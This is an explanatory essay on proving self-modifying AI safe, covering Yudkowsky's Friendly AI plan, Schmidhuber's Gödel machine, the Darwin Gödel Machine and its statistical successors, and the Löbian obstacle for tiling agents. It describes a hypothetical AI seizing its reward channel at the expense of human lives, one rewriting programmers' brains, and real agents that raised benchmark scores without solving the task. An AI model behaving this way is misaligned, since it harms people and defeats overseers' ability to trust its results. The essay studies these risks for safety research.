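Even if the programmers prevented this by tying the reward channel securely to what they meant, Yudkowsky thought the result would be disastrous. The AI would reshape everything within its reach to make it as likely as possible that the channel stays at its maximum, and it would give no weight to human lives. Unlike the definition in the case of the counter, this one perfectly captures what the programmers had in mind, but they had the wrong thing in mind.

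Tests could have revealed one of these mistakes. If the programmers ran the AI on a sealed computer and let it reach its own counter, they might see the reward climb while nobody touched the button. A proof cannot catch this because it only shows that the program meets a written definition, while people watching a test can compare what the AI does with what they want. But to see the AI misuse a dangerous ability, they would have to give it that ability, and the AI must not recognise the test. To learn by testing what the AI would do to keep a real button pressed, they would have to give it power over the people near the button.

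### Checking the specification against the programmers

Yudkowsky called the link between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable", because he thought human intelligence was all three. He wanted the AI to check the invariant against the programmers, as well as its code against the invariant. He did not want to set an invariant going "like a stone rolling down a hill" and hope that what he had typed matched what he had imagined.

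To do this, the AI would need a model of how it came to exist. Its programmers had an intention, worked out how to express it and typed the result, and they could have gone wrong at any point. An ordinary program simply runs what they typed, but the AI Yudkowsky had in mind would treat the text as evidence of what they meant and check the whole process for anything a human would call a mistake. In the reward example, it might notice that the programmers had gone to the trouble of attaching a button and pressed it only when they were pleased, and it could conclude that they had not meant an internal counter.

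He thought the AI should verify the behaviour of its transistors almost with certainty, but suggested "say, 90% probability" for the link to human intention. If the proof about the code has a 99.99% chance of being right and the link has a 90% chance, the chance that both are right is just under 90%, assuming they are independent. Making the proof ten times more reliable would raise this chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

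Near-certainty about the code still makes sense if every rewrite can introduce errors, whereas a misreading of the programmers happens once, at the start. The 90% figure was only illustrative, and Yudkowsky said he was still trying to work out how to do the checking.

There is also no obvious way to measure that probability. An engineer can check a multiplier's output against products calculated another way. But to check an AI's interpretation of what people intend, the engineer would have to ask them, and the AI has to interpret their intentions because people are bad at stating them.

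Yudkowsky wanted the checking procedure to examine itself too, to confirm that it was the procedure the humans had intended. This could expose inconsistencies, but it may miss a mistake that affects both the checker and the thing it checks. An example in the 2008 chapter illustrates this, although Yudkowsky used it for a slightly different purpose. Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". If someone defined it as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, a very powerful AI might rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible. If the AI then applied the same standard to the DWIM instruction itself, the instruction would pass, because the programmers would be satisfied with it too.

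An AI will not look for its programmers' mistakes unless they have built it to do so. It may understand what they meant and have no reason to care. People often object that a very intelligent machine would know what its programmers had meant. Yudkowsky answered in the chapter that "The code *is* the AI," and that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if it is wrong.

So the programmers have to get something right without the AI's help. In the plan's favor, this may be much less than the whole of Friendliness. Babbage's contemporaries would have needed only a correct way of learning astronomy, not correct astronomy itself. In the same way, programmers might manage with an incomplete account of what is good if they had a correct way of finding and repairing the gaps. But correcting a belief about the planets is easier in one respect, because observation can show that it is wrong,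 and Yudkowsky had no similar check for a wrong belief about what people want.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was far less hopeful in 2012. He argued that an AGI set to maximise a supposedly Friendly utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, would be extremely dangerous, an argument discussed in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Even if the Singularity Institute had a formal argument for its formula and a hundred highly qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

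This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's figure, and neither man had data. Karnofsky imagined a hundred experts checking the formula before the AGI acts on it, while Yudkowsky imagined an AI that keeps checking whether the formula is what its makers meant. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people could build Yudkowsky's kind of AI without first solving the problem it is supposed to help with.

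Participants in the same discussion also raised the possibility that an AI with an arbitrary goal might kill everyone as a side effect, whereas one that its makers had almost got right might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One participant replied that only a rather specific kind of mistake would produce something worse than extinction. If such mistakes are possible, the risk depends on how the specification might be wrong as well as on how likely it is to be right.

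The last problem, intending something good, has no technical content. Yudkowsky's example of an intention was "implement the collective volition of humankind". He had explained collective volition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as roughly what people would want together if they knew more and thought faster. The phrase is still far from an invariant, and people could reasonably reject it as a goal.

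Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguishes technical failure, in which a program does not work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing and it helps nobody even if it works. His example of philosophical failure was an AI programmed to implement communism, or any other political system, because its makers expect that system to make people happy. They would be giving the AI a means instead of the end, happiness, so it could not reconsider if the system made people miserable.

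A proof of goal stability would make this kind of failure worse. If the programmers chose a bad goal, the proof guarantees that every successor will keep it, even successors that understand far better than the programmers did why it is bad. This is a strong reason to want an invariant that allows for correction. But a theorem about an AI's goal rules out less when the AI has more freedom to reinterpret that goal.

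### Proving what an AI is trying to do

The proof Yudkowsky wanted covers only events inside the processor, so even a well-chosen invariant would not guarantee good results in the world. He had already explained why in the chat that Metaqualia posted in 2004, where he said that the effects of an AI's actions are uncertain because the outside world is uncertain.

In a draft called *Knowability of FAI*, Yudkowsky stated the theorem that if the transistors in the chip behave as they are supposed to, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". The theorem is about how the AI searches for its actions. As he put it, the AI would always seek, to the best of its knowledge, to move little old ladies to the other side of the street and to avoid the deaths of nuns; it might still fail to get the ladies across.

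The word "try" makes the theorem less ambitious, but the theorem is still hard to state because a formal proof needs an exact definition of "try to be Friendly." That definition would have to include the AI's complete criterion for choosing among actions, how it learns a model of the world from experience, and how it identifies the things in that model that its goal is about. For example, an AI that cares about old ladies needs a way to find them in whatever model of the world it later develops, even if that model uses concepts its programmers never had.

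*Knowability of FAI* also lists ways the AI could be dangerous even if the theorem is true. Some are deliberately far-fetched. Cosmic rays might strike all the transistors at exactly the wrong moment and replace the program with an evil one, or something like Descartes's demon might deceive the programmers into mistaking a hydrogen bomb for a computer. A more ordinary danger is that a false belief about the world leads the AI to do enormous harm while trying its best to help.

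A theorem about what the AI tries to do is weaker than what the 2005 post began with, which was a model that puts nearly all its probability on good outcomes. Even if the AI always tries, concluding that things will go well requires further premises, for example that the AI learns accurately and is competent enough not to cause a disaster before it has learned. Those premises are about the world, so people would have to support them with evidence, including test results.

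People can sometimes know a program's goal without being able to predict its actions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many. If they had tried, the program would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had to write a program that searched for moves leading towards a win, which meant giving up the ability to predict its moves. They could still be justifiably confident that the moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

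A simplified chess program shows what one could actually prove. Suppose it looks d moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula e. Taking scores from the point of view of the player to move, the value of a position s is

- V_0(s) = e(s) when the program looks no further, and
- V_d(s) = the largest value of −V_{d−1}(s′), where s′ ranges over the positions that one move can reach.

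If the game is already over, the rules of chess fix the value instead. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. One can prove by induction on d that a correctly written search always picks a move with the highest value. The proof covers every chess position without requiring anyone to predict the program's move.

If d were large enough to reach the end of every game, the program would never throw away a winning position. No computer can look that far ahead, so the theorem for a practical program is that it tries to reach positions that score well under e. This differs slightly from trying to win, because e is only the program's makers' estimate of who is ahead. A program that tries to win can also still lose, as Deep Blue did in the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov.

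The analogy between Deep Blue and Friendly AI is weakest on testing. IBM's team could find out how strong Deep Blue was by having it play, because chess players agree on who has won a game and can play another after a loss. With an AGI, people would disagree about what counts as success, and in the case that worried Yudkowsky they would not be able to try again after a failure.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concede that an assurance of this kind sounds odd. They imagine an engineer who promises that his aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They doubt that anyone could offer any other guarantee for a general intelligence, which will face problems its makers never thought of. People can't verify its behaviour in every situation, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do, and the assurance is worth having only if the verifier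 is sound.

They add that a rule such as "do nothing whose consequences harm people" works only for a system that predicts consequences. A toaster can't follow it because it can't predict what will happen if someone puts a cloth in it. To verify what an AI is trying to do, people therefore have to find its predictions and goals in the program, and they need a design that makes this possible. Deep Blue's programmers could find them because they had written the search themselves.

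### How far the comparison with computer chips goes

Yudkowsky's evidence that such proofs could be practical came from computer chips, such as the one with 155 million transistors. In the 2008 chapter he explained why the proofs require both people and machines. People make too many mistakes to check a proof of ten billion steps, while a machine can check one as reliably as a proof of ten steps. But when a machine searches for a proof on its own, the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

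Suppose there are ten possible inferences at each step of a proof. A program searching blindly for a 20-step proof has up to 10^20 sequences to try. If a person supplies three intermediate results that split the proof into four stretches of five steps, the program has at most 4 × 10^5 to try. The person doesn't need to be reliable, because a bad suggestion only wastes time.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AGI could combine the two roles when it modified itself. It would have the insight to invent large designs and find the intermediate results, and it would check each step mechanically. He described this as one way an AI "might remain knowably stable in its goals", and referred readers to a related idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

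The comparison holds well for the methods of proof, since both kinds of proof concern events inside a chip. Makers of both chips and AGIs can get around Rice's theorem, the limit discussed earlier for sorting and multiplication, by choosing designs they understand. Both also have a strong reason to get things right before release. Intel wrote off $475 million over the division bug in its Pentium chip because it could not correct the chips it had already sold. However, Yudkowsky overstated how thorough the industry was. Chip makers at the time proved selected parts correct, such as the arithmetic circuits, and relied on simulated tests for much of the rest.

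The comparison fails because nobody has a specification of Friendliness like the ones engineers prove chips against. A multiplier's specification fits on one line: for any two numbers a and b within its range, the output is a × b. Everyone agreed on what multiplication was before anyone built a chip, so a customer can recognise a wrong answer. A faulty Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374, and anyone could work out by hand that the answer is 1.33382. For Friendliness, there is no agreed answer to compare with the AI's. Anyone who checked the reward-maximising AI against its specification would have judged it a complete success.

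A chip also stays the same after it is manufactured, so engineers prove something about one design, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would have to prove something about designs that do not exist yet. A multiplier's specification covers only the two strings of bits it takes in and the one it returns, not what they refer to. For an AI, "human being" has to pick out actual people through cameras, text and whatever senses its successors build, and a theorem about the chip cannot establish whether it does.

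By 2026, producing proofs took less human work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the arrangement Yudkowsky admired, in which a small trusted program checks every step, but now either a human or a machine may construct the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for an AI writing both a program and the proof that it meets its specification. A person still writes the specification, which Yudkowsky had wanted the AI to check as well. These tools make it much easier to prove things about programs, but they do not remove the logical difficulty of a program that must trust its successors.

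## The Gödel machine and its successors that test instead of prove

Two years before Yudkowsky asked for a self-improving program that provably keeps an invariant, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a related design. The program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it proves that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The user specifies the quantity that counts as utility.

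The machine starts with two programs running side by side. A solver deals with the outside world, and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, itself included. Schmidhuber's usual example of a utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

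Here s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward that arrives as an input at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. Time spent searching for proofs lowers u if the machine could have earned rewards instead.

The searcher reasons from axioms in the initial software, which cover:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- which inputs count as reward, and what computation and actions cost
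- what the designers know about the environment, perhaps only a range of possibilities
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory
- the initial contents of memory, including the program itself
- the utility function

One of Schmidhuber's sample hardware axioms describes a 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each step, provided it does not overflow. Bentley's proof of binary search lacked such a condition.

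To build proofs, the searcher runs small programs that can change a proof only through six instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, and another records something the machine has just read from its own memory. None can add an unjustified line, so checking a finished proof is trivial. The searcher is looking for a proof of a "target theorem", which compares two futures from some time t₁:

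u(switch to the new program at t₁) > u(keep running the present software at t₁)

When it finds one, the machine checks that t₁ has not already passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new program. That program may then overwrite everything except the clock and the incoming data.

### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find a different one later. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of every program it would later find and adopt. A proof that switching is better than not switching therefore also proves that it is better than waiting.

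Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward an hour and has 1,000 hours left. It has found a program that earns 2 units an hour, and in ten hours it would find one that earns 5. If the first program deletes the searcher, switching is worth 2,000 units and waiting is worth 10 × 1 + 990 × 5 = 4,960, so the target theorem is false. If the first program keeps the searcher running, switching is worth 10 × 2 + 990 × 5 = 4,970, and the machine may switch if it can prove that this is more than waiting is worth. "Globally optimal" means only that switching is worth more than carrying on with this searcher and these axioms, so the new program need not be the best one possible.

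The utility of a switch also counts whatever the new software does later, including its own rewrites. This gives the machine a kind of goal stability. It may replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one, so it can't adopt a function that assigns enormous rewards for nothing. The new software need not keep requiring proofs, however. In a short survey, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that the guarantee extends to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. After such a rewrite there are no further proofs, so any guarantee about the machine's later behavior depends on the proof that justified the rewrite. If the new software does keep proving things from the same axioms, the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle.

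The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written down, so it cannot show that the function is good. Schmidhuber's usual example adds up reward inputs, which is also the goal of the green-button machine that Yudkowsky thought disastrous. Schmidhuber described two changes that would count as improvements under this function. In some environments, a machine gets the most reward by endlessly repeating one pleasurable action, and might delete most of its software because it no longer needs it. He also imagined a machine with a hundred-year life that spends ten years building faster hardware out of the resources around it.

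The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If the hardware axioms left out overflow, or the environment axioms ruled out the machine's actual environment, the machine could validly prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber suggested allowing for unreliable hardware by proving statements about probabilities, but those proofs would also need a source for the probabilities.

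Schmidhuber's reason for preferring proof to testing resembles Yudkowsky's. To test a strategy for its whole life, a machine would have to live that life, so it could test only one. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built learning systems that relied on measurement. These systems changed how they learned, and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. They worked on some difficult tasks, but past reward could not show that a change would be useful for the rest of a system's life.

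### Why no practical machine followed

Proof search is extremely slow. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-building programs and gives longer ones less. A program of l instructions, each chosen from K possible ones, gets a share of about K^−l. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program, but this factor is about K^l. With 20 possible instructions, it is about 10^13 for a program of ten instructions and 10^65 for one of fifty. A computer that runs 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^47 seconds to run 10^65 steps, which is far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

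Schmidhuber answered that, unlike earlier designs with a fixed searcher, the machine can remove such factors by rewriting its searcher. But the original, slow searcher has to find the first rewrite. He ended his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as extra axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them.

A faster proof search would still not help with changes whose benefit cannot be proved. Some benefits are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating its exact utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, an AI that writes software and gets a new tool for running tests. The tool may help the AI or confuse it, depending on how the underlying language model was trained and what the AI is working on.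 Nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer, and AI systems that write formal proofs do not supply them.

Schmidhuber accepted that the Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and replied that humans "cannot do much either" in such cases. This is unconvincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful, measure the results and reverse the changes if necessary. For certifying safety, though, a sound verifier should ignore unproved changes, even if this means the machine may never change at all.

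Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011, but in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) he said that construction was still under way. By then he had built Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and alter themselves and one another. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could inspect itself about 50 million times a second. A program in Sleight could easily cripple itself but could not crash the underlying system.

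Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of the system's behavior that the system itself could reason about. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They usually assume that the thing they reason about does not change, but here it would include the running prover itself. He doubted that anyone could program such a machine, start it and simply wait. He thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, with occasional tests and corrections, and he was working on a second project along those lines.

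*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible Gödel machine was elusive until capable language-model agents arrived. The best-known systems built from such agents, however, have dropped the proof requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's theorem to a design based on a language model, but keeps his requirement of a certified proof before each switch.

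### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting program but replaced proof with tests, because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system improves coding agents, which consist of a language model and the code that lets it edit files and run commands. The agents rewrite only that code, not the model. Since rewriting code is a programming task, they assumed that an agent that does better on programming tests will also be better at improving itself.

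The system starts with one agent and builds an archive. In each round, it chooses a parent from the archive, and a second language model reads the parent's test results and suggests one improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code to produce a new agent. The system discards the new agent if it can no longer edit code and otherwise adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

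The chance that the system chooses a given agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight has fallen to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. This lets weak agents contribute. The ancestry of the best agent in one experiment includes two changes that lowered the score. A Gödel machine could make such a sacrifice only after proving that it would pay off.

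After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired better editing tools, for example, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed, comparing them on samples of the tasks:

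| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Self-improvement mattered less, since a system in which the starting agent wrote every change still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. On the Polyglot sample, which had only 50 tasks, the full system led the version that always picked the best agent by four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the lead did not come from one lucky run. But the best agent's score fell from 38% on the sample to 30.7% on the whole benchmark, probably because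 the system had selected it for its score on the sample.

Tests with other language models gave mixed results. The agent developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini did only slightly better than the starting agent when run on two Claude models, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with one and 36.8% against 35.6% with the other. Zhang and colleagues took both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot figures support that only weakly.

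They also found that some variants raised their score without solving the problem it was meant to measure. Proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function could correctly prove that such a change was useful. Proof helps where tests cover only a sample of cases, because the target theorem covers everything the machine will do afterwards. But if Zhang and colleagues had insisted on proof, they would probably have had to give up nearly all the improvements their agents found, since nobody knows how to prove that a language model will work better with a different editing tool.

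They could rely on tests because mistakes did little harm. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, people monitored them, and the archive recorded where each change came from. The agents could not alter the archive or the way the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent's faults worse with every generation.

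Later systems scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two that scored 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, though such figures are hard to compare across different language models and task samples. Some newer designs also make the choice differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to the target theorem, which also counts a change's later effects. In Hyperagents, agents can edit the procedure for making modifications. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor the rewrite to the test. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that higher scores do not by themselves establish safety or improvement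 on other kinds of task.

### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes with no guarantee about its errors. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a middle course, in which a program adopts a change only after a statistical test shows that it raises the average score. They limit the total chance of error over the program's whole life to some figure δ, and divide it among the tests. For example, the k-th test may have a chance of at most

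α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

of approving a change that brings no improvement. With δ at 5%, this allows 2.5% for the first test and about 0.045% for the tenth. The sum of all the α_k is δ, so the chance of ever adopting a change that does not raise the average score is at most 5%, however many changes the program tries.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument about a billion modifications, because demanding stronger evidence each time makes the risk per change shrink fast enough to limit the total risk. The amount of evidence needed grows slowly. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test, a 90% chance of confirming a ten-point improvement takes about 2,400 fresh tasks on the first attempt and about 13,400 on the billionth. But even 2,400 is twelve times the 200 tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their most promising agents, and smaller improvements require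 far more.

The guarantee is a theorem about average scores, and it holds only if the test tasks represent the ones that matter, the objective stays the same, and the program cannot alter the testing procedure. Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite its own proof searcher, but Wu and colleagues had to put their verifier out of the program's reach. They say that the method can't correct a badly chosen objective and does not limit catastrophic losses. A change that improved the average by ten points but caused a disaster once in a million tasks would almost certainly pass.

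In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted its settings for a set of numerical calculations. When it adopted any change that looked good on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the statistical guarantee, none of 2,000 runs included such a change, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler method that used the same 5% error limit for every test also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In simulations with noisier evidence, the stricter method made fewer errors than the simpler one but ended with lower scores. Nearly all the errors it avoided were changes that made no difference, so avoiding them helped little.

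Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that such strictness can stop improvement almost completely. They let language-model agents revise their own instructions, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, using three benchmarks and two models. One version of Wu and colleagues' method never accepted a change, and another accepted three across all runs. When the agents accepted every change that scored higher on the validation tasks, an average of 45.6% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Gao and colleagues' own method, TRUST, reduced this to 2.8%.

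TRUST achieves this by guaranteeing less. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. With the main experiment's settings, the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted changes to lower performance by ten points or more. The actual results were far better than this guarantee. The theorem also assumes a limit on the bias that comes from reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues could not determine the exact limit from data.

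Despite its mistakes, accepting every change that raised the score produced an average final gain of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 for TRUST. Bad changes did little lasting damage because later rounds could make up for them. Yudkowsky's argument for proof was about an AI that might have no later round to make up for a bad change.

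## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky's 2005 plan needed a program that installs a successor only after proving that the successor will pursue the same goal. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a simple program of this kind and found that it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. They refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two MIRI workshops before *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post, announced their draft paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle".

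A tiling agent approves building successors like itself, which approve successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with this research, defines tiling more generally. A set of properties tiles if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the water never overtops the dam. It reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that covers ordinary arithmetic, the dam, the river and the AI's own program. The AI may take an action b only if it finds a proof in T of

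b → G

which means "if the AI does b, the water never overtops the dam". If it finds no such proof in time, it opens all the gates and leaves them open, which T proves to be safe.

Now the AI considers building a successor, B, that uses the same theory and rule but searches for proofs faster. Building B is an action like any other, so the AI needs a proof in T that building B keeps the water below the top of the dam.

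The AI cannot predict everything B will do. If it could, it would have little reason to build B. It has to argue from how B chooses its actions, much as Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it was trying to win without being able to predict its moves. Arbital uses the term *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict, especially a mind very like one's own. In the tiling work, the AI may therefore reason about its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "whatever action B takes, the dam is safe".

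An engineer who trusts T could make such an argument in three lines:

1. B takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. Otherwise it opens the gates for good, which is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever B does, the water never overtops the dam.

The AI can prove line 1 by examining B's program. But it has to do all its reasoning in T, and it cannot prove line 2 in T.

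### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. The theorem applies to any consistent or inconsistent theory that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. People who trust T accept this for every φ. Löb showed that T itself proves the formula only for those φ that T already proves.

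The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then goes as follows:

1. T can reason about what would happen if L had a proof. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, that formula would have a proof too.
2. □L would also have a proof, because T can check any finished proof of L and confirm that it is one.
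3. Putting these together, φ would have a proof. So T proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. That formula is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T can check this proof of L, so T proves □L. With step 4, it follows that T proves φ.

Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is a special case. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and if T proves that claim, it also proves that 0 = 1.

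Line 2 of the engineer's argument has to cover every action B might take, including closing all the dam's gates until spring. To trust B in general, the AI would have to prove in T that if T proves this action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the action is safe. The same goes for every other action, so if T could prove line 2, it would also prove that anything the AI could do is safe. If T is useful for running a dam, the AI cannot prove line 2 and so cannot approve B by this argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

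*A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a line of agents that all reason in Peano arithmetic. Each agent can quit, explode, or continue, which hands the choice to the next agent. Ideally they would continue indefinitely. Each agent starts with the highest payoff it considers and looks for a proof that some action is worth at least that much, moving to lower payoffs if it finds none. Suppose the next agent first looks for a proof that exploding has a high payoff. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, because exploding has a low payoff. But the present agent cannot prove this consistency in Peano arithmetic, so it cannot rule out that the next agent will find such a proof and explode.

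A special rule that the agent may always build exact copies of itself would not fix this. No improvement is an exact copy, so the rule would not help the dam AI build B. Under the rule, the agent could also build copies where they are a bad idea, such as on a computer with no connection to the gates.

### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest remedy in the 2013 paper gives the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be an ordinary theory. T1 is T0 plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2. An agent that uses T3 has line 2 of the engineer's argument as an axiom if its successor uses T2.

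| Agent | Its theory | Successors it can trust in general |
|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | those that use T2, T1 or T0 |
| Second | T2 | those that use T1 or T0 |
| Third | T1 | those that use T0 |
| Fourth | T0 | none |

The fourth agent can still operate the gates, but it can't approve another agent by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start their example at T7, which allows seven rewrites. They say this solution is not "particularly satisfactory" but might lead to better ones.

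An agent can avoid running out of theories in practice by starting high enough in the sequence. Anyone who believes that T0 proves only true statements has equally good reason to believe this of every higher-numbered theory, and a short program can list the axioms of the theory numbered 10^100. An agent that started there would have more rewrites than it could ever use. Even if it used up one theory per decision and made a billion decisions a second, it could continue for 10^91 seconds.

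An AI can still trust only systems whose theories are weaker than its own. If it discovered a useful new axiom, it could not use this argument to approve a successor that reasons with that axiom. Two AIs with the same theory could not trust each other, even though they are equally reliable. A very long chain also allows a very long delay, for a reason Yudkowsky described in a separate note in 2013.

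### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Since every later step is the same, it never presses the button.

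An agent falls into the procrastination paradox if it trusts its own future reasoning completely. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory (ZFC) can't trust its future self in this way, so it has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle has to let the agent trust itself to some extent, but not so much that it puts things off forever.

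The descending chain passes this test, but the delay can be long. An agent with T7 can leave the button to an agent with T6, and so on, but an agent with T0 cannot trust any successor and must press it. The delay is at most seven steps. If the first agent starts at 10^100, the button might not be pressed for 10^100 steps, although each agent has a valid proof that somebody will eventually press it.

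A more ambitious remedy in the 2013 paper, Marcello's Waterfall, uses an endless sequence of theories, each supporting trust in the next, so the agents never run out of theories. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post, points out that this remedy fails because of the procrastination paradox. Every agent believes that a later one will achieve the goal, and none has to do it.

The paradox raises a question that a commenter on *Tiling Agents*, another forum post, asked about a proposed design: if the agent proves that its action leads to the goal, when does it follow that the goal is achieved? Testing would not settle the question for the button, because a test can show that something happens but not that it never will. An agent that has left the button alone for a million steps may still press it at the next one.

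### Trusting a successor never to do harm

If the water ever overtops the dam, it does so on some particular day, and a long enough calculation of the river and the gates would reveal this. A single counterexample can therefore refute the claim "the water never overtops the dam", whereas no finite calculation can refute "the agent eventually presses the button".

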